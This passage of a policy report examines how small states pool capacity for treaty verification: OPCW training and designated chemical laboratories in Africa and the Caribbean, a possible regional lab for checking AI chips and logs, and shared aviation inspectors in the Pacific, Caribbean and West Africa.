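The East African Community has gone further towards having its own instructors. The OPCW began a project for the Community's members in 2016 at a training centre in Jinja, Uganda. Britain provides money and the Czech fire and rescue service provides technical help. The seventh course ran from 2 to 11 December 2024, with participants from Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Rwanda, Somalia, Tanzania and Uganda.

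The trainees worked through demonstrations and tabletop exercises before a field exercise, and took turns in command so that they could later teach others at home. In April 2025, 17 instructors from six of the seven countries attended a two-day online refresher, the fifth that the OPCW had offered them. Czech experts covered subjects including sampling, decontamination and control of the most dangerous area around a release. The OPCW says the refresher was effective in assessing and strengthening their teaching, but it gives no scores and doesn't say how many of the 17 had been at Jinja in December.

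Somalia sent people to Jinja to train for a toxic release, although it still had no national authority to file its declarations.

The wider investment in African instructors appears to be working. The 12 instructors on a hospital course in Nairobi in May 2025 came from five African countries (Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa) and Iran. Africa has an advantage over the Caribbean here because it can draw on several large states with military hospitals, chemical industries and specialist laboratories.

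### The regional network of national authorities

The officials who implement the treaty in each Latin American and Caribbean country hold regional meetings on verification through a network that Bolivia and Trinidad and Tobago co-chair. The twenty-seventh meeting took place in Port of Spain from 14 to 16 July 2026. The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Twenty-Seventh Regional Meeting of National Authorities* (2026) offered to pay for one representative from each state and to provide interpretation between English and Spanish. Governments could send more people at their own expense.

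The first day's programme covered national laws, declarations, inspections and "transfer discrepancies", where two countries' trade figures don't match. Later sessions dealt with customs training, laboratories, Resolution 1540 and the OPCW's online filing systems. National officials could give presentations, ideally no longer than ten minutes, on what had and hadn't worked. Meeting the official from a neighbouring country whose export figures don't match is probably at least as useful as the sessions for someone who does this job alone.

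The OPCW also offers a general course on the treaty for the staff of national authorities. It scheduled the 2026 course for Latin America and the Caribbean for 20 to 22 July in San José, Costa Rica, according to its *Call for Nominations for a General Training Course* (2026). That was the week after the Port of Spain meeting. A one-person office that sent its official to both would have been unstaffed for much of those two weeks.

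The OPCW also pairs national authorities so that an experienced office can work on another country's particular problems. Indian officials spent five days in Kenya in June 2024, and a Kenyan team made a five-day return visit in September. At that year's African regional meeting in Yaoundé, delegates from 39 states discussed using such pairings to tailor help to each country. Algeria and Morocco have offered to act as mentors. Pairing gives an official far more attention than a conference can, but it takes much of the mentor's time, and the network in the Americas would need many willing mentors to reach all its small members.

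### Trinidad and Tobago's missing law

Trinidad and Tobago opened the July 2026 meeting without a law establishing its own national authority. Its Ministry of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs was filling that role "pending the enactment of implementing legislation", according to the ministry's *Opening Remarks by the Honourable Minister of Foreign and CARICOM Affairs* (2026). The minister told delegates that the country had one of the largest petrochemical and energy-based industries in the Caribbean and was a major exporter of ammonia and methanol. The minister also said the country had consistently met its treaty duties and promised that the legislation would remain a priority.

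Those statements can all be true. A ministry can ask companies for production figures and send them to The Hague, and a big exporter has good commercial reasons to answer. The difficulty comes when a trader refuses or lies. After a forum on national laws in Bridgetown in October 2023, the OPCW (2023) noted that a state without comprehensive legislation may have limited ability to investigate, prosecute or penalise people who break the treaty's rules. Trinidad and Tobago was one of the 12 Caribbean states represented at the forum.

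A lack of training cannot explain the gap either, and more places on a course in Bridgetown would not get the bill through parliament. The country belonged to the group that took the British-funded courses in 2013 and sent people again in 2025. Officers in the foreign ministry's legal division do the national authority's work, and the country was experienced enough to co-chair the regional network. It will also sit on the Security Council, and therefore on the 1540 Committee, in 2027 and 2028.

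The OPCW also trains groups of states in the political work of passing national laws. In April 2025 it brought 53 representatives of 23 African states to Windhoek, Namibia, for a conference that included advice on advocacy and parliamentary procedure. Only 48 percent of African members had enacted relevant legislation by then. The OPCW also reviews draft laws, which helps small ministries that have no treaty lawyer. During the year it reviewed drafts from Namibia, Sao Tome and Principe, and Seychelles, and went through them with officials from the first two.

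### What remains after a course

A course adds to a country's lasting capacity only if the right person attends and is still in the job when the skill is needed. Organisers can influence who attends. For a 2026 emergency course for English-speaking African states, the OPCW planned a month of online study for up to 35 people, a nine-day practical stage in Pretoria for 25 of them, and a webinar in December. Each candidate had to be endorsed by their national authority, according to the OPCW's *Call for Nominations for an Integrated Advanced Course and Exercise* (2026). The online stage lets the organisers see which participants do the work before paying for their travel.

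Keeping people is harder, even for the length of a training programme. In October and November 2024, 18 police and other law enforcement officers from eight French-speaking African states took the first two parts of a course on investigating chemical incidents. Only 14, from seven states, completed the advanced part the following April. The OPCW gives no reason for the drop, and some of the missing four may have been busy that week. Still, the group shrank by more than a fifth in about six months, and a state that sent only one or two people would lose at least half of its trainees if one left.

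Good training can also help people leave their jobs. The OPCW's Associate Programme gives chemists and engineers about two months of training, including time at a university and in a chemical plant. The OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025) presents it as a success that a number of former associates have joined the OPCW's staff. These moves presumably benefit the treaty, but a ministry with only one chemist is left with none if that person goes.

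One remedy is to work through the academies that train customs officers. In December 2024 the OPCW, the World Customs Organization and Angola held a workshop in Luanda for customs academies in Portuguese-speaking countries. Participants discussed how to add the treaty's rules to the national customs curriculum, so that every new recruit would learn them. Sharing expertise by language instead of geography suits a country such as Sao Tome and Principe, whose immediate neighbours mostly speak French or Spanish. Training through academies only works where there is one, and an island with a few dozen customs officers may have to use a neighbour's.

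The trainees also need equipment when they get home. The 2026 programme in Bridgetown set aside half an hour on Friday for everyone to return their protective gear. Barbados and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines sent people to the 2025 course, yet both told the OPCW that year that they had no national programme or measures for protection against chemical weapons. Suriname said the same. Barbados's answer seems inconsistent with its 68 trained people and two incidents handled. Its officials may have read the question narrowly and left out a fire service that deals with all kinds of chemicals, or whoever filled in the form may not have known about the training.

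Even well-equipped teams lose skills they don't practise. The two-year gap between courses in the Caribbean was too long for them to serve as regular practice, unless trainees held their own exercises in between. The OPCW has also changed its training cycle for first responders from two in-person and three online courses to one online course and one stay of seven training days. It wanted to avoid repeating topics and to save money, and the new cycle also helps small fire services, which have to release an officer only once. But under the old cycle, a second trip some months after the first had made trainees use their skills again.

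### Measuring more than attendance

The OPCW evaluates much of its training, but the most detailed published results concern other programmes. Participants in its courses on the peaceful uses of chemistry rate the content and the teaching, and those in laboratory courses also take theoretical and practical tests. The OPCW also surveyed national authorities and former participants about its chemical safety and security programme from 2022 to 2024. Ninety percent of participants said their understanding had improved significantly or very significantly, and 96 percent said they had shared what they learned with colleagues.

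Surveys like this have a weakness because people who enjoyed a course abroad are more likely to answer, and to answer favourably. The national authorities' replies are more useful because the authorities were also asked what happened afterwards. Although 86 percent thought the programme had helped national capabilities or the implementation of the treaty, only 68 percent had any follow-up under way or planned, and 23 percent said they had none.

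Two other OPCW projects could show more. Customs trainees write action plans to carry out when they return home. A preliminary assessment of those plans was on the agenda of both the Port of Spain meeting and the African regional meeting that the OPCW (2026) announced for the same year. The OPCW (2024) had also begun work on an online tool for African states to assess their own readiness for chemical emergencies. Results from either project do not seem to be public.

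No published evaluation of the Caribbean emergency courses appears to record how many trainees are still in post, what equipment they have or how they perform a year later. Phoning the twelve agencies that sent people to Bridgetown in February 2025 would be an easy way to find out how many of those trainees still work for them.

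## Shared laboratories

No laboratory in the Caribbean or Africa has OPCW accreditation to analyse the kind of samples that trainees in Bridgetown learn to take. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, which leaves 169 of the treaty's members without one. Denmark and Italy are among the 169, so small states are not unusual in relying on foreign laboratories.

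### From the site to the report

The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules for most stages of handling a sample. At an industrial plant, the plant's staff or government representatives normally take the sample while OPCW inspectors watch, and the state may keep a portion. The inspectors analyse the sample on site if they can. If it has to leave the country, they seal and label the container and keep a record of everyone who handles it. The OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands then checks the seals, divides the sample and sends it to designated laboratories. At least two of them must analyse it and report to the OPCW, which compares their findings.

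A government that dislikes the result can challenge any of these steps, starting with collection. After the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Syria, in April 2017, OPCW investigators could not safely visit the town, so they relied on samples collected by others. They acknowledged that they could not verify the whole chain of custody, and Russia attacked their findings partly on that ground. Better laboratory analysis would not have settled this dispute, because it was about who had collected the samples.

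The analysis can also cause a dispute. In April 2018, after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, the Russian foreign minister announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a precursor of BZ into a control sample to check the quality of the Swiss work. Laboratories also had to find that precursor, 3-quinuclidinol, in a 2025 proficiency test (OPCW, 2025). The routine check had become grounds for disputing the result, and outsiders had to rely on the OPCW's account of which sample was the control.

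Using two laboratories guards against contamination, a faulty instrument or a biased analyst, since laboratories in different countries are unlikely to make the same mistake. It also helps because most designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence research agencies, so a government could accuse any one of them of favouring the country that runs it. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation does not disclose which laboratories work on a case and binds them all to confidentiality.

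A small state that sends a seized powder to a neighbour for use in a domestic prosecution gets none of these protections automatically. It has to arrange the second analysis itself, keep a sealed portion for the defence and agree beforehand who may open the package.

### How the OPCW tests laboratories

The OPCW normally runs two environmental proficiency tests a year. One experienced laboratory adds chemicals to samples and sends them out, and another helps evaluate the answers. Each participant receives two sets containing a sample, a control and a "matrix blank", according to slides published by AFAD, Türkiye's disaster agency. A matrix blank is the same soil, water or other material without the added chemicals, so the analyst can identify what was already there.

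The laboratory has to identify the chemicals the organisers added and prove that they are there. It gets an A if it identifies every chemical with enough supporting data, and a B if it falls short on one. It gets a C if it identifies more than it misses, and a D if it identifies fewer than half. Reporting a chemical that isn't there earns an F, however good the rest of the work is. The penalty is severe because a false positive in a real investigation could lead to a false accusation against a state.

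A laboratory must support its identifications with data as well as name the right chemicals. In the test that ended in March 2026, Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but received a D because its data did not prove any of them (OPCW, 2026). Tanzania's Government Chemist, an unscored trial participant, reported six and proved none. A customs officer might use such a result to decide what to worry about, but it would not withstand an opposing expert's challenge in court.

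Laboratories must also work quickly. Staff at Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory, say they have 15 days from first opening the samples to report the result, and describe working long hours and weekends. The OPCW (2025) allows 15 calendar days from receipt in its separate test for biomedical samples, such as blood and urine. An Indian customs and revenue laboratory failed the environmental test in August 2025 only because its report was late.

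Participants in an OPCW test see a preliminary evaluation, discuss it with OPCW staff and have two weeks to comment. Any laboratory that made an error must explain the cause and the remedy before it can enter the next test. A regional laboratory could copy this procedure to give analysts a way to contest a finding before anyone relies on it.

### Who qualifies in 2026

To become a designated laboratory for environmental samples, a laboratory needs:

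- a quality system that meets the international standard ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent, with accreditation for analysing chemical warfare agents
- participation in at least three of the last five proficiency tests
- three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests

A designated laboratory must normally take a test every calendar year. Under a 2015 decision by the treaty's members, it can also earn credit by analysing real samples for the OPCW. The OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) sets out the proposal. Newcomers can't use this route because the OPCW sends real samples only to designated laboratories.

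Fourteen of the 29 laboratories on the March 2026 list are in Europe, counting Russia, and 11 are in Asia, counting Türkiye. The United States has two, and Brazil and Australia have one each. The OPCW had temporarily suspended four laboratories, so they could not receive real samples. These were probably the ones in Japan, Poland and Romania and one of the two in India, because no others on the list had a C or worse in recent tests. Keeping a laboratory up to standard is evidently difficult even for countries with large chemical industries.

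Africa had no designated laboratory until recently. The forensic institute of Algeria's gendarmerie asked the OPCW for an assessment in 2014, and its scientists then trained at a Finnish designated laboratory. In 2023 the institute was paired with a German military laboratory, with European Union funding. The OPCW (2024) announced the institute's designation in July 2024 and called it a major achievement because there were now designated laboratories on every continent.

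Algeria's laboratory was still on the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) in August 2024, but it was not on the March 2026 list. It had held the designation for less than two years, after ten years of preparation. Between the two lists, it scored a B on one test and an F on the next. In the second test, it correctly identified six of the seven chemicals but also reported one that the evaluators classed as a false positive. The F is the likely reason it was dropped, although the OPCW does not seem to have published a notice withdrawing the designation. Without the false positive, it would have scored a second B, which would still have fallen short of the standard.

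The other African laboratories need to improve more, as their results in the last three tests show. The first column comes from the OPCW (2025) evaluation of the test that ended in March 2025.

| Laboratory | March 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algeria, gendarmerie | B | F | No entry |
| Morocco, gendarmerie | No entry | C | C |
| Nigeria, food and drug agency | D | C | B |
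| South Africa, Protechnik | C | Withdrew | B |
| Kenya, Government Chemist | No entry | No entry | Trial: 3 of 7 proved |
| Morocco, police | No entry | No entry | Trial: 7 of 7 proved |
| Tanzania, Government Chemist | No entry | No entry | Trial: 0 of 7 proved |

Under the OPCW's rules, none of them could have qualified during 2026. Nigeria and South Africa would each need an A in both of the next two tests, and on the usual timetable the second would end in March 2027. No Caribbean laboratory entered any of the three tests.

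### What training and twinning have achieved

Since 2019, Britain has funded a project that, according to the OPCW (2024), aims to establish a designated laboratory in Africa. It has also supported laboratories in Latin America. One phase helped six laboratories in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, with practice tests and courses in Finland and Spain. The OPCW (2023) reported that five of the six then took an OPCW test and improved their performance.

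Nigeria's laboratory proved the presence of one of the eight chemicals in the test that ended in March 2025, then five of seven in the second test and six of seven in the third. The first improvement was a real advance, since only two of the 17 regular participants in the second test got an A. The later rise from C to B means less, because five other laboratories, including those of Japan and Romania, made the same move between the same two tests. The third test may simply have been easier.

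Twinning pairs a laboratory with one that has already qualified. The OPCW draws up a plan, and visiting scientists can spend up to six months at the qualified laboratory. The host is expected to provide its expertise and resources free of charge, which limits how many partners it can take on.

Of the countries in the regions these projects serve, Brazil has had the most lasting success. Its army laboratory became the first designated laboratory in Latin America and the Caribbean in 2021 and was still designated in March 2026. By then it had also evaluated other laboratories' answers in a proficiency test.

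A laboratory can help its neighbours without being designated by the OPCW. The OPCW's *Invitation to Apply for an Analytical Skills Development Course* (2026) announced that Protechnik in Pretoria would host a two-week course for African chemists in June 2026. Ouma's *Government Chemist formally receives Testing Laboratory Accreditation Certificate* (2026) reports that Kenya's Government Chemist has received ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. The Kenyan government expects this to strengthen evidence in criminal cases and public health decisions. For OPCW designation, the laboratory would still need accreditation specifically for chemical warfare agents.

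### When neighbours can share a laboratory

The director-general of Nigeria's food and drug agency told the Nigerian Tribune that the agency's laboratory, once designated, would cover West Africa and some other parts of the continent. Neighbouring states would then be customers of a Nigerian agency, with no obvious say in its budget or in which samples it handled first.

Caribbean governments jointly own the Caribbean Public Health Agency (CARPHA) and fund it along with donors. It began work in 2013, replacing five older regional health bodies, and runs a reference laboratory in Trinidad. Members fly clinical samples there under the international rules for infectious substances, which require two leakproof containers, one inside the other, in a strong outer package. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several islands that could not yet test for the virus sent their swabs to Trinidad. Trinidad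 and Tobago then closed its borders in March 2020, so samples could no longer travel on ordinary passenger flights just as demand was rising.

The Caribbean Public Health Agency (CARPHA) suits small states because its staff handle disease samples every week and health ministries can justify the cost without mentioning weapons. Chemical weapons samples are so rare that a regional laboratory built only for them would spend most of its time on practice tests. Most of the candidate laboratories in Africa avoid this problem because they already do other work, such as forensics or checking food and medicines.

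The case for sharing is strongest when equipment is costly, each country needs it only occasionally and samples can be shipped. Chemical analysis easily meets the first two conditions. A single instrument can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an island might need it to test a suspected weapon once in a decade. The Turkish slides list four kinds of mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by the masses of their fragments. According to the slides, laboratories combine different methods to get a reliable answer.

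Transporting samples is difficult, although some evidence lasts well. Laboratories often look for what remains after a chemical agent breaks down, such as thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas reacts with water and appeared in all three recent tests. But an airline may refuse to carry an unidentified poison, and the Chemical Weapons Convention generally requires 30 days' notice to the OPCW before a chemical on its strictest list crosses a border. Officials can't tell whether that rule applies to a liquid they haven't identified. Neighbouring states would need to arrange permits and a carrier before an incident.

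Even the proficiency tests have transport risks. In the test that ended in August 2025, South Africa's laboratory withdrew after the organisers had sent the samples but before it received them. The OPCW gives no reason, so the withdrawal may have had nothing to do with the delivery. However, the Turkish slides list testing transport capabilities among the purposes of the exercise.

A designated laboratory would not necessarily receive samples from its own region. The OPCW's Director-General chooses the laboratories for each case, and in a dispute between two neighbouring states, a laboratory in a third might seem partial to one of them. Small states would benefit mainly from the laboratory's routine work, such as identifying a seized powder or a chemical that leaked at a port.

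### A regional laboratory for AI hardware

No regional laboratory for verifying AI hardware appears to exist, but one could help inspectors in several ways. They might send it a processor removed from a data center, so that it could check whether the processor is the declared model and whether anyone has altered it. They could also send a seal they had placed on a cabinet, to find out whether someone had opened and replaced the seal. Specialists at the laboratory could compare logs, the records that machines keep of their activity, with the operator's declaration.

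These jobs meet the same conditions as chemical analysis. Microscopes that can examine a modern chip are expensive, a small state would rarely need one, and chips are easy to mail. Neighbouring states could also adopt proficiency testing by sending the laboratory a mixture of untouched and deliberately altered chips without saying which were which.

Splitting the sample would be harder because a chip, unlike a liquid, cannot be divided between two laboratories. It has to go to one after the other, and if the first cuts it open, little is left for the second to examine. Logs are easier because inspectors can give both laboratories identical copies. They can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, which will no longer match if anyone changes the copy. The hash does not show that the log was accurate when the operator produced it, so collection would remain the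 weak point, as it was at Khan Shaykhun.

The material could also be difficult to obtain. Advanced AI chips are subject to export controls, so sending one to a neighbouring country might require a licence. Unless a law or contract obliges them to, operators may refuse to release logs that reveal their customers' business or details of how they train their models.

A laboratory could identify a particular chip, but inspectors would have to visit the data center to determine how many others are operating there and what they are computing.

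## Shared inspectors in aviation and nuclear safeguards

Small states have shared inspectors for years in civil aviation, where they must meet the same rules as large states. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets these rules, expects every member to license pilots, certify airlines and airports, and keep checking them afterwards. *Building a more resilient Regulatory Oversight System* (2025), from the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), reports a PASO official's remark to an ICAO symposium in Singapore that Pacific island states have comparatively little air traffic but the same obligations as larger states.

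One or two people can't handle a state's aviation oversight, because an engineer who can judge an airline's maintenance records may know nothing about airport fire services or radio beacons. ICAO (2026) says a state needs technical staff in every area of safety and security, regardless of how much flying it has. When ICAO studied the Pacific in 2019, several states had fewer than six people for flight safety, and some had none. Many had fewer than 15 for all areas combined.

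Governments also have a stronger reason to act on aviation than on Resolution 1540. Guthrie (2010), in *South Pacific Civil Aviation Safety and Security Through Regionalism*, warned that states that fall short of the standards risk losing the air routes their trade and tourism depend on. Before the pandemic, tourism made up almost 70 percent of the Cook Islands' economy, so its government had a strong reason to keep the main airport certified. Aviation therefore gives some idea of how well pooling works when low priority is not the main obstacle.

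### How the Pacific office works

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) is based in Port Vila, Vanuatu. Its ten members are Papua New Guinea (by far the largest), Vanuatu, Solomon Islands, Samoa, Kiribati, Tonga, the Cook Islands, Tuvalu, Nauru and Niue. Australia, Fiji and New Zealand are non-voting associate members.

PASO hires most of its inspectors as consultants. Each member country has a work plan and asks PASO for the specialists it needs. The inspectors check airlines, airports and other operators under the member's own law, using ICAO's standards as the base. They send their findings and recommended corrections to the national aviation authority, which remains responsible for acting on them. According to PASO's *Audits and Inspections*, the service covers 16 of the 19 annexes that contain ICAO's standards. The national authorities of Australia, Fiji, New Zealand and Papua New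 Guinea can supply further specialists on request.

One of the three annexes left out covers accident investigation. ICAO says PASO could not take on that role and stay independent, presumably because an investigator might have to ask whether PASO's own inspectors had missed something. Most Pacific island states can't sustain their own investigation authority, so ICAO suggests agreements with countries that have one, such as Papua New Guinea.

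PASO has a small pool of inspectors. In early 2026, its *Meet our Inspectors* listed ten people: three for air navigation, two each for airports and airworthiness, and one each for security, flight operations and weather services. Seven are listed under New Zealand, two under Fiji and one under Vanuatu, the only full member of the three. The Vanuatu inspector had coordinated PASO's technical work for more than two years before she became an airport inspector in January 2026. According to ICAO, the office had no full-time technical inspector until it appointed one in late 2025.

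PASO had hoped to include citizens of its member states in its inspector pool by 2022. The people it hires instead are very experienced, and the only flight operations inspector on the list has spent more than 52 years in aviation. If he retires or falls ill, all ten members lose him and have to rely on whoever a larger neighbour can lend.

### Eight days in the Cook Islands

PASO's annual report for 2021 describes in detail one set of visits to the Cook Islands. The country had closed its borders in 2020, and many of its aviation certificates and licences were coming up for renewal. The most urgent renewals were for the three pilots who test all the country's other pilots. Their two-year examiner ratings were due for renewal in April 2021. A PASO coordinator spent about two weeks arranging tickets, insurance and entry papers for an inspector, who flew in to assess the three pilots in March,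 when there were only two flights a week.

In early May, five inspectors arrived for eight days. One examined six small aircraft and the local airline's maintenance organisation. The airline's five-year recertification had fallen due in 2020, when PASO could only review documents from abroad while local staff followed up on the findings. The team also audited the two main airports, including their security, air traffic control and telecommunications. Because the specialists were there together, they could look at problems that involved more than one field.

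The airport authority was replacing cracked runway pavement at the time, and the airport inspector reviewed that work too. New pavement should last 30 to 40 years, so a country of 17,000 people has little reason to employ someone who knows how to check it.

The visit also helped train a local inspector, who shadowed the visiting airport specialist at Rarotonga and then carried out the on-site audit of the second airport, Aitutaki, with the specialist advising remotely. The aviation authority's director said the inspectors had finished all their reports within a few days of returning home. This is PASO's own account of a success, and the director had asked for the visit, but it does show that a shared team can do a concentrated block of work that the country could not have done alone.

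In 2021, PASO worked remotely for most members. National staff went to the site while an inspector elsewhere guided them and reviewed the evidence. PASO completed 54 certifications this way. Two members accounted for 32 of them, and three had none.

### What the workdays measure

PASO delivered 568 days of regulatory oversight in 2024 and reached every member, according to its summary of its annual report. These appear to be inspector-days (one inspector working for one day). If so, the five inspectors in the Cook Islands would have used about 40 of them. The total averages about 57 days per member.

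The 2024 figure is higher than before the pandemic but below the peak. Scoop's *Positive Outlook Forecast For Pacific Aviation Safety And Security Services* (2022) gives 519 audit workdays for 2019, 239 for 2020 and 683 for 2021. PASO may not have counted workdays in exactly the same way each year. It also normally charges for its services, but in 2021 Australia gave AUD 2 million so that members could have most of them free, which makes that year unusual.

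The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) offered its members free surveillance, meaning checks on operators between certifications, but reported limited uptake. An expired certificate can ground an airline, so an authority has to find an inspector before the deadline. Skipping a surveillance check has no such immediate effect, and the check might bring bad news. PASO concluded that it needed to persuade members of the value of surveillance and get it into their work plans. A regional team that waits for requests may therefore do too little of the work that catches problems early.

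A count of days also doesn't show whether the inspectors' work led to any changes. Ten days of work that led an airport to repair its fire engines would be worth more than fifty days spent on a report nobody read. PASO's summary for 2024 does not include how many of its inspectors' recommendations members carried out.

### Twenty years of money trouble

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office began with a US$1.5 million loan from the Asian Development Bank. Kiribati, Papua New Guinea, Samoa and Vanuatu guaranteed the loan. Two of the guarantees needed parliamentary approval, which took a long time and delayed the start.

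The founders expected fees from airlines, airports and national authorities to cover the office's costs within five years. Guthrie found that members had used the office less than planned and had been slow to pay their subscriptions and bills. The office had too little work to spread its fixed costs over, so it could not lower the price of each inspection, and it was using up the loan faster than expected. Guthrie thought that many members could not afford the service. She also noted that PASO had never published an annual report, although its treaty required one.

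ADB's *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)* reached similar conclusions. It warned that, as of 2011, the office could eventually fail unless it found secure funding soon. It also called the early management weak and reported that some members wanted the office's finances managed better and more openly. Yet it judged that the project had proved the concept of providing technical services jointly to small, poorly resourced states. Inspectors may do good work even for an office that is running out of money, so both judgements can be right.

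In the evaluation, ADB also considered PASO to have a significant advantage over hiring inspectors directly from a larger country, because its members get dedicated advice and administrative help along with the inspection. But ADB expected that developing local experts would take many years and more money. *Pacific Region*, ADB's separate validation of the project, added that the planners should have done more to find out whether governments were likely to align their policies.

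The World Bank then paid for a long reform. PASO said that when the project began in 2013, it had limited capacity, no clear strategy and unsustainable revenue. The World Bank's *Pacific Aviation Safety Office Reform Project Additional Financing II* (2018) sets out a further US$3.85 million in funding. The plan included US$650,000 to train current and future inspectors and US$350,000 to prepare a safety levy and a system for members to share all the office's costs from January 2020.

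At the end of the project, PASO's members called it an outstanding success. The World Bank's *Pacific Islands* (2023) rated the outcome satisfactory, the bank's own performance moderately satisfactory, and monitoring and evaluation only modest. The lowest rating matters most here because monitoring should supply the evidence for the other two. The bank had also narrowed the project's aim during the project, from ensuring effective oversight across the region to strengthening PASO's ability to coordinate it, so the satisfactory rating is stronger evidence about the office than about flight safety. One of the bank's lessons was that building an institution usually takes longer than its standard five-year project.

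PASO still depends on donors after the reform. New Zealand agreed in September 2021 to provide NZD 9.1 million over five years (PASO, *New Zealand five-year funding support for Pacific aviation safety and security*). In August 2026 it promised another NZD 3.6 million over two years, partly for core operations (PASO, *New Zealand grants Pacific Aviation Safety Office NZD 3.6 Million*). Each grant comes to about NZD 1.8 million a year, so annual funding has stayed flat before inflation, but the commitment has shortened from five years to two, which will make it hard for PASO to offer young inspectors a career.

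In a pilot assessment before the pandemic, ICAO marked 139 of its questions about PASO as unsatisfactory. PASO said in 2021 that it had submitted plans to correct the problems in three technical areas, but according to ICAO's 2026 roadmap, it has not reported on its response to the recommendations. ICAO also found that PASO has no process for assuring members that its inspectors are competent, and that members do not ask for one. The inspectors' careers suggest that they are competent, but a national authority has a duty to document its inspectors' competence even when it hires them through a regional office.

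### What audit scores can and can't show

ICAO audits national authorities by asking a long list of questions about their laws, staff, licensing, inspections and other work. A country's score is roughly the share of questions it answers satisfactorily. The average for the 11 Pacific island states with scores was 36.79 percent in the 2019 study and 36.73 percent in May 2025, while the world average rose from 66.59 to 70.29 percent.

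| State | Link to PASO | Last audit | Score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cook Islands | Member | 2013 | 4 |
| Nauru | Member | 2008 | 25.64 |
| Papua New Guinea | Member | 2025 | 80.55 |
| Samoa | Member | 2010 | 46.92 |
| Solomon Islands | Member | 2014 | 32.30 |
| Tonga | Member | 2019 | 36.78 |
| Vanuatu | Member | 2016 | 43.65 |
| Kiribati and Tuvalu | Members | Never | None |
| Fiji | Associate member | 2019 | 76.25 |
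| Marshall Islands | None | 2010 | 41.70 |
| Micronesia | None | 2010 | 16.63 |
| Palau | None | 2010 | 19.55 |

The scores don show whether PASO helps. The seven full members with scores average 38.5 percent, the same as the other four states. But without Papua New Guinea and Fiji, which each have more than 70 staff of their own, the averages are about 32 percent for members and 26 percent for the rest.

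The main problem is their age. ICAO audited Nauru in 2008, the year it says PASO formally became a regional oversight body, so Nauru's score can't reflect much of PASO's work. Only Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Tonga had an audit between the 2019 study and May 2025. ICAO concludes from the flat average that safety oversight did not improve. For most of these countries, though, the flat average mainly shows that ICAO has not been back. (The scores in the table average slightly more than ICAO's figure for May 2025, perhaps because it had not yet counted Papua New Guinea's latest result.)

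The two groups also differ in other ways. States chose whether to join PASO, and those with the weakest authorities may have had the most reason to join. The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau follow American aviation rules, while many of the others use New Zealand's. The audits also cover areas PASO can't change or doesn't handle, such as national legislation and accident investigation.

A better test would compare audits of the same countries before and after they began using shared inspectors, alongside similar countries that did not use them, and would record how many inspector-days each country used. No such study appears to exist. ICAO may at least address the oldest scores by setting a time limit on audit results. A senior official said in *Insight* (2026), ICAO's newsletter about its audits, that there was a clear need to explore a limit, though ICAO had not decided on one.

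### ICAO's case for a stronger regional office

In September 2026, ICAO told the region's aviation directors that Fiji and Papua New Guinea had made significant progress and could probably maintain their own oversight systems. For most of the other 11 Pacific states, it considered a complete national system in every specialism "unlikely to be sustainable". It called a stronger regional arrangement centred on PASO the most pragmatic way to improve oversight.

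The alternative ICAO describes is for each country to build its own authority on the scale of Fiji's or Papua New Guinea's. In Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, a staff of 70 would be about one in every 140 inhabitants. ICAO's case therefore rests more on the lack of a realistic alternative than on PASO's record. ICAO says PASO is short of secure funding and technical staff, and so has much the same difficulty attending meetings and training as most of its members.

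ICAO's roadmap for the region lists 25 items of work up to 2030, costing about US$13 million in total. Training accounts for US$8.2 million, including US$6.4 million to set up a regional training centre. About US$1.1 million would pay for a new assessment of PASO, an experienced adviser for it, and a system for vouching for its inspectors. None of the items covers PASO's running costs. ICAO wants a sustainable funding model for the office but does not have one yet, and it depends on partners for most of the US$13 million.

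Pooling saves money on some of the cheaper items. Only four Pacific island states belong to a regional aviation security programme whose benefits include software for training baggage screeners. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) could join on behalf of all ten of its members for an estimated US$174,000. PASO is also testing a common set of procedures, documents and inspection tools in one member state before introducing them in the others. Inspectors who use the same checklist in every country need less preparation for each visit.

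Other parts of the plan depend on governments. Members have not yet ratified a revised treaty that would give PASO a firmer basis, and several need new laws before they can formally delegate work to it. ICAO rates the roadmap as high risk, meaning it will probably miss its timetable unless everyone involved commits to it.

### A single authority in the Caribbean and a support office in West Africa

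Six Caribbean states have gone much further than PASO's members by sharing a regulator. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, based in Antigua and Barbuda, regulates aviation there and in Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. It licenses pilots and certifies airlines itself, so its inspectors work for it all year and don't have to wait for each government to invite them. In its 2019 study, ICAO considered a similar authority for the Pacific but preferred an office that supports national authorities.

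The Caribbean body has some international standing. ICAO included it, along with 13 national governments and two European bodies, in a group studying the future of ICAO's audits, including how to make them more useful to small states. But its six member countries share a rating, so all of them were affected in 2020 when the US Federal Aviation Administration lowered it to the category for regulators that do not meet ICAO standards. Tonga and Samoa are rated separately, so a poor result for Tonga does not change Samoa's rating.

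In West Africa, the Banjul Accord Group Aviation Safety Oversight Organisation (BAGASOO) serves Cabo Verde, the Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Like PASO, it supports national authorities and does not replace them. Its advantage over PASO is that two of its full members, Nigeria and Ghana, have large aviation authorities with experienced inspectors. PASO has to rely mainly on New Zealand, which takes part as a donor and associate.

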